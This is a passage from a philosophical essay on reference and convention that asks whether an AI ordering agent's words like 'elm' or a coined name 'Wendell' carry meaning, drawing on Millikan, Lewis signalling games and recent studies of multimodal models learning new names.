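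*Would you still call this Dax?* (2026) tested whether models that take both text and images would use invented names they had just learned from the conversation. They did so most readily for unfamiliar objects and least for things they already had a word for, and GPT-4o Mini had a particularly strong preference for the existing word. Children are similarly slow to accept a second name for something they can already name. These models would probably have adopted a name a clerk gave an unfamiliar box more readily than they would have called a beech an elm, though newer models may differ. Keeping "elm" for elms is what a speaker who defers to the community would do, but it could also be habit. The experiment tested whether the models used the new names, not whose use they considered correct.

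### History and a shared language

Ruth Millikan also thinks that a signal's content depends on both its producer and its consumer, but she thinks it depends on their history too. When animals signal to each other, the consumer is another animal rather than another part of the same mind. A honeybee's dance guides other bees to nectar, and the dances and the bees' responses to them evolved together. The dance is about the location of nectar because earlier dances helped the bees, and so kept being performed, when they sent bees to places that had nectar. Millikan explains words in a similar way. A word stays in use because using it and responding to it in a certain way has benefited both speakers and hearers often enough.

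This gives a standard that the two players lack. People kept saying "elm" because saying it got them elms when they wanted them, so the clerk who sends a beech departs from the practice that kept the word in use. One clerk's habit can't change what the word refers to, though a whole region's habit could in time. The name "Wendell" has no such history, so on Millikan's view one would have to appeal to the history of the practice of naming things.

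It is less clear that the agent is the right kind of producer. The clerk and other English speakers have learned to adjust their use of words to one another's, whereas the agent learned from what some of them wrote. In *The Vector Grounding Problem*, Coelho Mollo and Millière point to robots whose training ties images, language and movement to success. They argue that some internal states of these models survive training because they help choose actions that bring about a particular state of the world. The same could be true of an ordering agent if its developers trained it on deliveries that somebody had checked.

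Above all, the game leaves out the language that both players already share. The agent and the clerk both knew the word "elm" before they met, and both use it with other people. Suppose the agent deals with 50 nurseries, and 49 of them follow convention A. The agent succeeds with 49 nurseries if it follows A everywhere, but with only one if it follows B everywhere. The two conventions were equally good for a pair with nobody else to talk to, but A is much better for this agent.

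The game also omits grammar. A clerk who has never had an order for "two small elms, but not before March" can still understand it by combining familiar words, whereas Lewis's players have a separate habit for each whole signal. In the game, the sender and receiver want the same result, but a clerk with surplus hornbeams might want to send those instead. Both players also find out whether the tree was right, which an agent can do only if somebody tells it.

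The game is closer to what happens with the box. "Wendell" had no public use as a name for it, so the agent and the clerk had to settle on one between them, though they used ordinary English to do so. Liapis and Panagopoulos (2026) argue in *Technohybridism* that machine-generated wording can become part of a community's norms, but only if people take it up, correct it, reuse it or build it into their institutions. They distinguish a regularity in how people use an expression from a norm for using it. If the nursery staff begin to call every unlabelled box a wendell, that is only a regularity at first. Once they start to correct newcomers who use the word for labelled boxes, there is a norm for using it, and the agent that invented the word can misuse it.
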